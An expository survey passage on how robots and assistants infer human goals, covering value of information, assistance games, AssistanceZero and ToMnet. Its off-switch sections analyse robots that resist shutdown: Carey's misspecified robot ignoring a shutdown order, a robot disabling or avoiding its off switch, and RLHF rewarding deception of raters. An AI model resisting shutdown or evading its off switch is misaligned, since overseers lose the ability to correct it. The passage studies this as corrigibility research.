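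This matters less in the tasks that Seo and colleagues chose, where a wrong guess usually means a wasted trip to an empty cupboard. Two agents had to find three to five objects and put them in the right place in one simulated home, and transport ten objects in another. The table compares PCE with the best of four earlier systems, which rely more on messages between the agents.

| Language model | Steps to finish: PCE | Steps to finish: best rival | Objects delivered: PCE | Objects delivered: best rival |
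|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49.6 | 53.9 | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 62.6 | 70.8% | 67.5% |

PCE performed best with all three models. In the first home with GPT-4o mini, its agents sent fewer than two messages per task, while agents using the competing methods sent six to ten. Twelve people who worked with PCE rated it above versions that never sent messages or sent one before every physical action.

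The tree accounts for only part of this. With GPT-4o mini, the planner alone needed 46.7 steps, about the same as the best rival, so adding the tree saved four steps but used 66% more text. That is a modest gain, given that the first home had only ten test episodes. The advantage over the planner alone persisted, however, with larger Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The evaluator's estimates are also rough. When four experts scored the same paths from 1 to 5, its estimates differed from theirs by an average of 0.91 for likelihood and 1.10 for gain. Seo and colleagues call this strong alignment, but an evaluator that always answered 3 would be off by only 1.2 on average if the experts' scores were spread evenly over the scale. The estimates can still help the agents avoid poor plans, since paths containing an assumption that experts judged invalid scored lower on average (2.5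 against 3.6). They would be unreliable for deciding whether Ana's coffee is above or below 0.83.

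## Asking, probing and deferring to learn what the other agent wants

So far, the robot in Ana's kitchen has chosen its actions using the evidence it already had. It could also get more evidence first by asking which drink she wants, giving her a choice that will reveal this, or offering the coffee and letting her refuse.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting:

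VOI = Σ P(*o*) × max EU(*a* | *o*) − max EU(*a*)

The sum runs over the possible answers *o*, and each maximum is over the robot's actions *a*. The robot picks its best action after hearing the answer in the first term, and without hearing it in the second.

If Ana always answers truthfully, asking lets the robot hand over the right drink, which is worth 10. If it doesn't ask, its best action is to put out both tins, which is worth 5, so her answer is worth 5. Questions also interrupt people. If we subtract 3 for the interruption, asking is worth 7, which is still more than putting out both tins.

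| Probability that she wants coffee | Hand her the coffee | Put out both tins | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.74 | 2.2 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.85 | 5.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 5 | 7 |

Handing over the coffee without asking is better than asking only when the probability that the person wants it is above 0.9. When the robot couldn't ask, the threshold was about 0.83, so having the option to ask should make it require more confidence before acting on a guess.

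The value of information is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer and act as it would have without it. Asking is a mistake only when the penalty for asking exceeds the value of the answer, which can easily happen if answers are unreliable. If Ana names the drink she wants only 95% of the time, acting on her answer has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Subtracting the penalty of 3 for asking leaves 5.5, barely more than the robot gets from putting out both tins.

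Many systems choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove, which is easier to compute than their value. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. At a probability of 0.74, Ana's answer removes 0.83 bits. It would remove just as much if the wrong drink were worth −2 instead of −20, but the answer would then be worth only 3.1, barely enough to justify asking. If Ana is going to fetch her own mug, asking which of two she prefers could remove a full bit and be worth nothing.

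### Planners that never ask

Some planners would never ask Ana anything, however cheap the question. They use hindsight optimisation, also known as QMDP, which values each action as if the other agent's goal will become known immediately afterwards:

*Q*(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*g*) × *Q*g(*a*)

Here *b*(*g*) is the probability of goal *g*, and *Q*g(*a*) is the value of taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible for that goal afterward.

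Suppose Ana is reading the newspaper and will do nothing to reveal her goal for a while. Asking her reduces the robot's reward by 3, and waiting a moment reduces it by 0.1. Hindsight optimisation values asking at 10 − 3 = 7 and waiting at 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, because it assumes that the robot will know her goal after either action. The robot therefore waits, and since each new calculation gives the same result, it keeps waiting for as long as she reads.

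A planner that reasons about its future beliefs avoids this. It values a belief *b* as

*V*(*b*) = max [*r*(*b*, *a*) + Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) × *V*(*b*′)]

where *r* is the immediate reward and *b*′ is the belief the robot would hold after taking action *a* and observing *o*. Waiting leaves the belief at 0.74, so the best the robot can do after waiting is to ask then, for a total of 6.9. Asking now is worth 7. The robot gets credit for knowing Ana's goal only if its action would actually tell it something. The price is that the planner has to consider every belief it might come to hold, which is why POMDPs are hard to solve.

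Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, deliberately accepted the flaw. They studied a robot arm that a person steers with two joysticks while software adds movements. The software infers a distribution over the objects the person might be reaching for, then moves the arm to reduce the expected cost over all of them. It can often help before identifying the goal, since moving forward may bring the hand closer to every object on the table.

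They argue that hindsight optimisation suits this task because the person is always moving the joysticks, so the robot gets evidence without seeking it. The method is also fast to compute, and they expected people to find constant requests for information frustrating. The longer version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), notes that the method assumes the best case and so never overestimates the true cost.

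The software counts only the joystick movements as evidence of the person's goal. If it also counted the arm's own motion, each move the arm made towards a cup would raise the probability the software assigns to the person wanting that cup.

Ten people with experience in robotics used this system and a standard one, which picks the most likely object and gives more help as its confidence grows. With the new system, they grasped objects faster and used the joysticks less. Yet their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the standard system) to 7 (the new one). With so few people, this was not significantly different from neutral, but Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer the new system. One participant found it a little faster but disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. The quickest help may not have the highest utility if people also value being in control.

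### Leaving only the revealing choice

A robot that lacks evidence of what someone wants can sometimes get it by acting, without having to ask. Ana has to boil water for either coffee or tea, so the robot would learn nothing about her choice from watching her fill the kettle. If the robot fills the kettle and fetches a mug, her next step is to reach for the coffee or the tea.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, automate this idea. They look for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would act differently. They score a situation *s* by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

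*M*(*s*) = Σ *D*(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the distribution over the person's next action if they have goal *i*, and *D* measures how far apart two distributions are. The score is high if four goals lead to four different actions, and zero if they all lead to the same one.

In one cooking task, a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. The robot simulates sequences of up to four moves, alternating between its own and the person's. It favors sequences in which its own actions are useful for many recipes and the person's actions would change its beliefs the most. It takes the first step of the best sequence, observes the person's response and plans again.

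In simulation, a recipe took an average of 18.7 steps with none wasted. The new method added 0.70 steps, while a robot that mainly tried to maximise information gain added 7.02 because it tended to commit to specific ingredients before it knew the recipe. Bayesian Delegation, the method from the shared-kitchen study, added 11.0 when adapted to this task. A version of the new method that ignored what had already happened added 9.46, so it matters that the robot keeps track of which steps are done. The full method usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the recipe.

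These margins are partly due to the rules of the task. Neither cook may wait or repeat an action, so once the robot has fetched everything that the recipes share, the person has to reveal the goal. A real cook could do something that reveals nothing about the recipe, such as wiping the counter. The simulated people also never made mistakes or changed their minds. On a physical robot, Ghose and colleagues tried only two recipes, with a researcher as the partner. Their method wasted one step on the first and three on the second, while the alternatives wasted seven to ten.

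They also tested the idea on someone who doesn't want to be understood. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot seeker lets the hider see it, so that the hider flees towards a place where the escape routes divide. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which route the hider takes. In a laboratory test, with a researcher driving the hider along set routes, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average, 24 fewer than when it chased the hider directly and 39 fewer than when it searched at random. The technique doesn't need the person to cooperate or even notice it, so a household robot that uses it could learn things its owner would have declined to say.

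### Choosing questions in conversation

A system that can talk can choose from far more questions than a robot can from probing moves, so it needs a way to find good ones. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) had GPT-4 propose eight yes-or-no questions at a time for a simulated shopper who wanted one of ten products. GPT-4 also judged which answers to each question would be consistent with each product. The system then asked the question it expected to reduce entropy the most. In 150 shopping tasks, the system did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions of its own choosing. Guaranteeing that the right product is found among ten takes at least four yes-or-no questions, since three can separate only eight cases.

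This method looks one question ahead, whereas CUP, the system in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026), plans whole conversations. CUP has up to five turns to identify which of 300 items a simulated user wants. At each turn, a language model suggests questions with a set of possible answers, or suggests committing to an item. A tree search then simulates how the conversation might continue after each suggestion. A correct final choice adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 0.5, and each turn subtracts 0.1. Expected information gain adds a small bonus.

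With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, CUP found the right item in 82% to 90% of conversations, depending on the type of product. The best earlier method found it in 56% to 70% and took slightly longer. The next table shows success rates when Ling and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| How the system chooses what to do next | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.4% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
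| Information gain, one step ahead | 65.2% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Several steps ahead, no information bonus | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Several steps ahead, with the bonus | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Looking ahead helped more than measuring information. In theory, a perfect planner wouldn't need the bonus, because a useful answer already raises the chance of a correct choice later. The bonus probably helped because the search is limited to 50 simulations per turn, too few to discover every useful question by trial.

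The users in both studies were language models that had been told which item to want, so they always had a definite goal that was on the list. Real shoppers are often still making up their minds. CUP also counts the user's first message again on every turn, because after each answer it multiplies each remaining item's probability by that item's similarity to the whole conversation so far. That may do little harm when the system only has to rank items, but a robot deciding whether its probability for Ana's coffee is above or below 0.9 would need more accurate probabilities.

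### The assistance game

In all these methods, the person behaves much as they would without the robot, or answers when it asks. But if Ana knows that the robot is trying to work out what she wants, she can choose actions that make it obvious. To represent this, the robot needs a model in which both of them are working on the same problem.

An assistance game is such a model. Fern and others introduced the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others developed it in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game for a person and an assistant with these parts:

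- the possible states of the world, and the probabilities with which actions change them
- a set of actions for each player
- a set of possible goals θ, with a prior probability for each
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*H, *a*R; θ) that depends on the state, both players' actions and the goal, and that both players receive
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, the person sees θ and the assistant doesn't. Together they try to maximise

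*J* = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*, *a*H, *a*R; θ)]

In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal, not on whether the person approves of what it did. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards responses that people rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so that method can reward deception. It also gives a model little incentive to ask a clarifying question when a confident answer would score well. In an assistance game, asking is one of the available actions, and the assistant takes it whenever the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

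If the assistant treats the person's way of choosing actions as fixed, the game becomes a POMDP in which the person's goal is the hidden part of the state. This POMDP is very hard to solve. Finding the best pair of strategies for the two players is even harder, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that it is intractable in general, even when the players want the same thing.

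### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for tiny problems with at most about 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their game, a person wants to build a particular house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

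They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, it doesn't know what the house looks like, so most of the blocks it places are wrong and lose it points. It learns to avoid these losses by not building, and so never learns that it could work out the plan by watching.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that combined a neural network with tree search to play board games. Its network also predicts what the person will do next and what reward each action will bring. During training, the search uses these predictions to try out possible futures, so the assistant can choose helpful actions while it is still unsure about the house. They compared the methods using a simulated person trained to imitate human players, on houses that the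 assistants hadn't seen:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did 21% less work and more of the house got built. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the network could act well without it.

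Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. They rated it much more helpful than one trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. This behavior came from inferring the player's goal, because someone who wanted high walls would have had no reason to break the block. Nobody had programmed the assistant to treat a broken block as a correction.

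The approach depends on having a good prior over goals and a good model of the person. In Minecraft, the researchers had a collection of houses to learn from and an exact rule for scoring blocks. They suggest extending the method to assistants that write code, where a set of tests could replace the house plan, but no such tests exist for most of what people ask of an assistant.

### Signals that settle the goal at once

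AssistanceZero's simulated person doesn't deliberately try to inform the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what can go wrong when an assistant assumes that people never try to inform it deliberately.

In their example, a person and a robot are stacking blocks and have already placed two, one on top of the other. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

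Suppose the robot gives shape A a prior probability of 0.25. It assumes that the person just takes any step that fits their goal. Someone who wants A will certainly add a block at the side, while someone who wants B will do so half the time. If the person adds one at the side, the probability of A rises to

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

This is still below a half, so the robot adds a block on top and finishes shape B. If the person instead puts a block on top, the robot is certain that they want B and finishes it. A person who wants A therefore can't get it, whatever they do, because of how the robot interprets their actions. The same happens whenever the prior for A is below one third.

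The remedy is to reason through a few levels, as in the nested models of an interactive POMDP:

1. A level-0 person takes any step that fits the goal and ignores the robot.
2. A level-1 robot interprets steps as if they came from that person, and responds with some noise.
3. A level-2 person predicts the level-1 robot's response and chooses the step that leads to the best result.
4. A level-3 robot interprets steps as if they came from the level-2 person.

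A level-2 person who wants B puts the block on top, since a block at the side might lead the level-1 robot to add another there. Only a person who wants A would then put the block at the side, so when the level-3 robot sees one there, it becomes certain that the person wants A, even if its prior for A was very low.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if two conditions hold. Each goal must have signals of its own, and each signal must be as good a step towards its goal as any other action. An algorithm can check both conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to the person times the number available to the robot.

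The level-3 robot is certain because it assumes a perfectly rational level-2 person. Suppose it meets people who don't signal, and a quarter of them want A, as its prior says. Half of those who want B will put their block at the side without thinking, and the robot will then build A. It builds the right shape for 62.5% of these people, whereas the level-1 robot, which always builds B, is right for 75%. With people who do signal, the level-3 robot is always right. Overall, it is right more often than the level-1 robot if more than a third of people signal.

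Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of worry that their robot responds more to what people do, even when its model of them is inaccurate, which gives them more control over the result. In the example, a person who wants A can never get it from the level-1 robot, whereas someone who gets the wrong shape from the level-3 robot could have got the right one by acting differently. They tested the method only in the block-building example, without human participants, so nobody yet knows how quickly people would learn the signals.

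### Letting Ana refuse

The robot could also tell Ana that it is about to hand her the coffee, then wait to see whether she objects. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of choice for a robot that a person might want to switch off. The robot can act at once, which has an unknown utility *U* for the person, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. It can also announce the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

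A rational person who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so the result of waiting is the larger of *U* and 0. Whatever *U* turns out to be, this is at least as good as *U* and at least as good as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do by deciding for itself. The left side is strictly larger if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The difference is again the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether *U* is positive.

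In the kitchen, the coffee is worth 10 with probability 0.74 and −20 with probability 0.26. If Ana refuses, nothing happens, so proposing coffee is worth 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 0 = 7.4, compared with 2.2 for handing it over. The difference of 5.2 is the expected loss that her veto prevents. Proposing also beats the direct question, which is worth 7, but only because we assumed that refusing takes her no effort.

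The robot has to treat her refusal as a judgement about the coffee. If it assumed she pressed the switch at random, waiting for her decision could only hinder it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose Ana judges wrongly with probability *e*, refusing a coffee she wants or accepting one she doesn't. Proposing it is then worth

0.74 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.26 × *e* × 20 = 7.4 − 12.6*e*

This falls below 2.2 when *e* is about 0.41. If the robot can also put out both tins, it should stop proposing much sooner, when *e* is about 0.19.

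How much error the robot should tolerate depends on how unsure it is. If the probability that she wants coffee is 0.99, handing it over is worth 9.7 and proposing it is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot should ignore the veto of anyone who is wrong more than 2% of the time. If the robot were completely certain, any chance of error would make proposing the coffee worse than handing it over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

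They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Δ is the gain from letting the person decide. π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how steeply this probability rises as the action gets better. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the corrections were random. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is unsure enough, and the person is good enough at telling good actions from bad ones, that the first term is larger than the second.

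Later papers keep this pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem using Harsanyi's lottery, which draws the utility of the robot's action, and stresses that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is boundedly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

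In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible.

The robot also gains less from deferring as it learns what the person wants. In the kitchen, letting a perfectly rational Ana decide gains 20 × (1 − *p*) over handing her the coffee, where *p* is the probability that she wants it. The gain is 5.2 at 0.74 but only 0.2 at 0.99. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a related limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

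### Carey's objection

None of this is alarming if the robot becomes confident only when it is right. But Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that people most need an off switch when something is wrong with the robot, and that the same fault may remove its reason to obey.

In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is at least 2 whatever θ is.

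This robot is still uncertain about θ and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But nothing it could learn about θ would make the risky action look worse than the safe one, so it ignores the person's advice. If the person tells it to shut down, it carries on, because it expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from continuing. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, each with a loss of 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since the robot can never gain more than 2, the person has no strategy that makes the game worth playing.

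The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about *U* are correct, and a robot with the wrong reward function has the wrong beliefs. The observer that became sure that Ana's goal was coffee while she was putting away cups has the same problem. At odds of billions of billions to one, it would expect to gain almost nothing from letting her veto its actions, and it would treat a refusal as a slip.

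Forcing the robot to shut down when told to, whatever it believes, works in Carey's example and lets the person get an expected value of 0.9. It stops working if the robot can avoid the situation in which the person can give the order, because the faulty robot expects to do better by avoiding it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down all the time, even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing makes it indifferent to the order, but then the smallest side benefit, such as another use for the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

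Another reply is to give the robot a broader prior, so that it also doubts its own reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent uncertainty accurately and warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. They left the effects of a misspecified model to later work. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that relies on much less, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

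The robot could also test its model before trusting it. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and others in which the robot follows the person's instructions for a fixed number of steps. It then checks whether its model would have predicted those instructions, and uses its own judgement only if the model passes. This should catch many faults, including some sign errors, since a robot that expects the person to recommend the risky action will soon see that they don't. But like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, it can't catch errors about situations that don't arise during the trial. It would also pass a robot that mistook Ana for an anti-planner who wants tea, and that robot would then hand her the tea.

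## Neural networks that learn to infer minds

Most of the observers described so far rely on a hand-written model of choice, such as a planner with a softmax rule. ToMnet, a neural network, instead trains on the behaviour of many simulated agents and learns to predict what each one will do next. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave it neither a model of planning nor an algorithm for inference, so it has to learn both how agents behave and how to draw conclusions from their behaviour.

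### Three networks in one

ToMnet meets one agent at a time. It sees some of the agent's past episodes, each in a different small maze, and then makes predictions about a new episode. The network has three parts, which train together:

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Character net | The agent's past episodes | A character embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what is distinctive about this agent |
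| Mental state net | The current episode so far and the character embedding | A mental-state embedding, which summarises what the agent has in mind now |
| Prediction net | Both embeddings and the current state of the maze | Probabilities for the agent's next action, the objects it will pick up and the squares it will visit |

ToMnet's weights stay fixed after training and contain what the network has learned about agents in general. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and each agent's embedding to a posterior. Even when given no past episodes, ToMnet predicts that an agent will move out of corners and take the only object within reach. The comparison is loose because the weights also contain the learned procedure for turning behaviour into an embedding.

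### How prediction leads to Bayes' rule

Amortised inference means training a network to output the result of inference directly. Suppose a network is trained on the behaviour of a million people in the two-cupboard kitchen, whose goals and beliefs vary according to the observer's prior for Ana. Of those who walk left and find the coffee, 30.8% then turn right. Training penalises the network by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what the person did. The average penalty is lowest if the network gives turning right a probability of 0.308 for everyone who has just walked left.

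Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After the first step, the probability that Ana wants tea is 0.26, so the probability that she turns right is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.308. In general, the best possible output after a history *h* is

P(*a* | *h*) = Σ P(*m* | *h*) × P(*a* | *m*, *h*)

where the sum runs over the possible minds *m*. The network can learn to output the left side without ever computing the terms on the right.

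*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) makes the general argument that training of this kind turns probabilistic inference into curve fitting. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) tested this on networks with memory and found that fully trained ones behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. The guarantee of optimality applies only when the network observes agents from the population it trained on.

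### Random agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues first tested ToMnet on agents so simple that the researchers could calculate the correct answers. Each agent moved in one of four directions or stayed put, with fixed probabilities that did not depend on the maze. These probabilities came from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. Its parameter α defined a "species" of agent. When α is 0.01, nearly every agent has one action that it almost always takes, whereas most agents mix their actions when α is 3.

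They trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species. The network saw between zero and ten single actions by an agent and predicted its first action in a new maze. For an agent that has gone left *n* times in *N* observed actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(left) = (*n* + α) / (*N* + 5α)

| Evidence | P(left) if α = 0.01 | P(left) if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One step, to the left | 0.96 | 0.25 |
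| Five steps, all to the left | 0.99 | 0.40 |

ToMnet's predictions were close to these exact answers. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, an agent's position in it depended on how often the agent had taken each action, and those counts are all the information about the agent that Bayes' rule uses here.

Predictions got worse when a network was tested on a species it had not trained on. Under the formula, an observer that assumes α is 0.01 and sees the agent step left once gives each other action a probability of about 0.01. If the agent comes from the species with α = 3, it will take one of those other actions 75% of the time. An observer with the wrong assumptions can therefore be very confident and usually wrong, as with hand-written models.

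A network trained on both species learned to infer which one it was observing. Suppose the species are equally common. The first action gives no evidence about the species, so after one step to the left the probability of another is halfway between 0.96 and 0.25, or 0.61. If the agent goes left again, the probability that it belongs to the predictable species rises to 0.79; otherwise it falls to 0.05. This is hierarchical inference, because the observer learns about the agent and its group at the same time.

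Rabinowitz and colleagues say these results should surprise nobody, given what was already known about neural networks and inference. They argue that understanding another agent begins as an inference problem, which a network can learn to solve.

### Agents with goals

In the next experiments, each agent preferred one of four objects and planned its route. The penalty for each step was 50 times as large for one in five agents, so these agents usually took the nearest object. After seeing an agent walk a long way to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, its prediction was less certain. Like the food-truck model, ToMnet treated a detour as evidence of preference, but nobody had programmed it to do so.

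The next agents were neural networks. Some were blind, some could see a 5 × 5 window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. On new agents, ToMnet gave the true next action a geometric mean probability of 48%. This fell to 42% without the mental state net, 38% without the character net, and 33% without either. When the researchers gave the prediction net both embeddings from the wrong agents, the probability fell to 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five actions.

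### False beliefs and limited sight

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues made agents visit a star before collecting their preferred object. When an agent reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5 × 5 window could see a change up to two squares away. If it saw its preferred object move, it became much less likely to head back to the old location, but if the move happened out of view, it still went there.

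ToMnet received the whole maze as input, so it had to work out which parts the agent could know about. After training on 40 agents, it predicted both patterns in 40 new ones. However, it did not learn an exact limit to the agents' sight, and it slightly overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

The results looked much the same when ToMnet's training episodes contained no swaps, and so no agents misled by one. ToMnet seems to have learned that agents respond to what they have seen, which is enough to predict what a misinformed agent will do. But it has no separate variable for the agent's belief, so we can't determine from this experiment what belief it would attribute to the agent.

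The researchers therefore trained the agents to report their beliefs about each object's location, as probabilities for the maze's 121 squares and for "absent". A new ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted that agents with smaller windows would report more false beliefs. Its embeddings clearly separated blind agents and those with 3 × 3 windows from the rest, but hardly distinguished agents with 7 × 7 windows from those with 9 × 9 windows, because these agents behaved so similarly.

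This method must be trained on what agents actually believe, which people rarely provide. The agents' reports also came from a separate output of the same network and had no influence on their actions, so an agent could in principle report one belief and act on another.

### What a planner can do with the predictions

ToMnet gives probabilities for what an agent will do or report, but not for which mind the agent has. In the basic version, the character embedding is a single vector, not a list of possible minds with a probability for each. The vector can still summarise a whole posterior rather than just a best guess, as the action counts do for the random agents. But a planner can't read from it that Ana wants tea with probability 0.26.

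Predicted actions are enough for some decisions. A robot that only has to keep out of Ana's way can average over where she might go without knowing why she would go there.

Predicted action probabilities are not enough for some purposes. Suppose one visitor always wants the same drink, but the robot doesn't know which, while another chooses by tossing a coin every morning. The robot gives each a probability of 0.5 of walking left. Asking about a favourite drink would help the robot predict the first visitor's choices for weeks, but it wouldn't help with the second visitor because the coin decides each time.

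The planner can recover part of this difference by simulation. It adds an imagined walk to the left to each visitor's record and runs the network again. If the first visitor steps towards their goal 90% of the time, the probability that they walk left the next day rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while the second visitor's stays at 0.5. The planner can therefore estimate how much it would learn by watching, at least about future behaviour.

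It still can't calculate the value of handing Ana the coffee, because that depends on what she wants. Extra outputs for goals and beliefs would help only if they captured how the two depend on each other. ToMnet outputs a separate distribution for each object's location. In the kitchen example, a robot with separate probabilities for Ana's goal and belief stayed silent when it should have told her where the tea was. A network trained on agents alone in mazes would also have no evidence of how Ana responds to being told where something is.

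Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version that replaces each embedding with a Gaussian distribution, so the network can represent uncertainty about the embedding. A penalty pulls this distribution towards a fixed prior. For blind agents, whose movements can't reveal which object they prefer, the part of the distribution that represents preference correctly stayed at the prior. But the distribution is over abstract coordinates that researchers have to interpret afterwards, and its width depends partly on how strong they make the penalty.

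### Naming the beliefs and desires

The network that Doering and colleagues trained on simulated pedestrians represents beliefs and desires explicitly. One part takes ten of a pedestrian's past walks and outputs a preference for each of 24 destinations. Another compares these walks with five recent ones and outputs the probability that the pedestrian thinks each destination is open. If someone who used to visit a café has stopped going, they may believe it has closed. A final part predicts the destination from these preferences and probabilities and a summary of the current walk. It has no other access to the pedestrian's past, so a researcher can change a belief or a desire and see how the prediction changes.

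The table below shows how often three models correctly predicted the destinations of familiar pedestrians who held combinations of false beliefs that were not in the training data. The control network was trained on the same beliefs and desires but did not have to use them to make its predictions.

| Model | After half the walk | After the whole walk |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse planner | 34.0% | 94.4% |
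| Control network | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| Network with explicit beliefs and desires | 34.4% | 51.9% |

The inverse planner overtakes the networks at the end of the walk because it correctly assumes that the simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. The networks average over every step, so the last step has little effect on their predictions. The advantage over the control is also uncertain, because in a separate comparison with five training runs of each network, the control was right more often on the standard test (25% against 20%).

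The inferred beliefs are not very accurate. They are right for 76% of places, but pedestrians believe that only 13.5% of places are closed, so a model that always answered "open" would be right 86.5% of the time. Doering and colleagues prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "closed" answers that are correct with the share of places believed closed that the model finds. The network scored 33% to 39%, while always answering "open" would score zero and always answering "closed" would score 24%. When the researchers made false beliefs more common, the network's score rose to 52%, but always answering "closed" would then score 46%.

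Changing a pedestrian's desires works much better than changing their beliefs, which hardly affects the network's predictions. Replacing the pedestrian's preferences with a uniform preference for one category, such as food, raised the total probability of places in that category by an average of 34 percentage points. Marking the true destination as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulator walks to a place they believe is closed.

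### Hidden variables without labels

Outside a simulator, nobody can supply people's true beliefs and desires for training. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tried an approach in *HiVAE* that needs only the destinations. Their network has three layers of Gaussian variables, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, and learns to set their values in whatever way best predicts where people go. They tested it on 100 simulated walkers on a real campus map with 3,185 locations.

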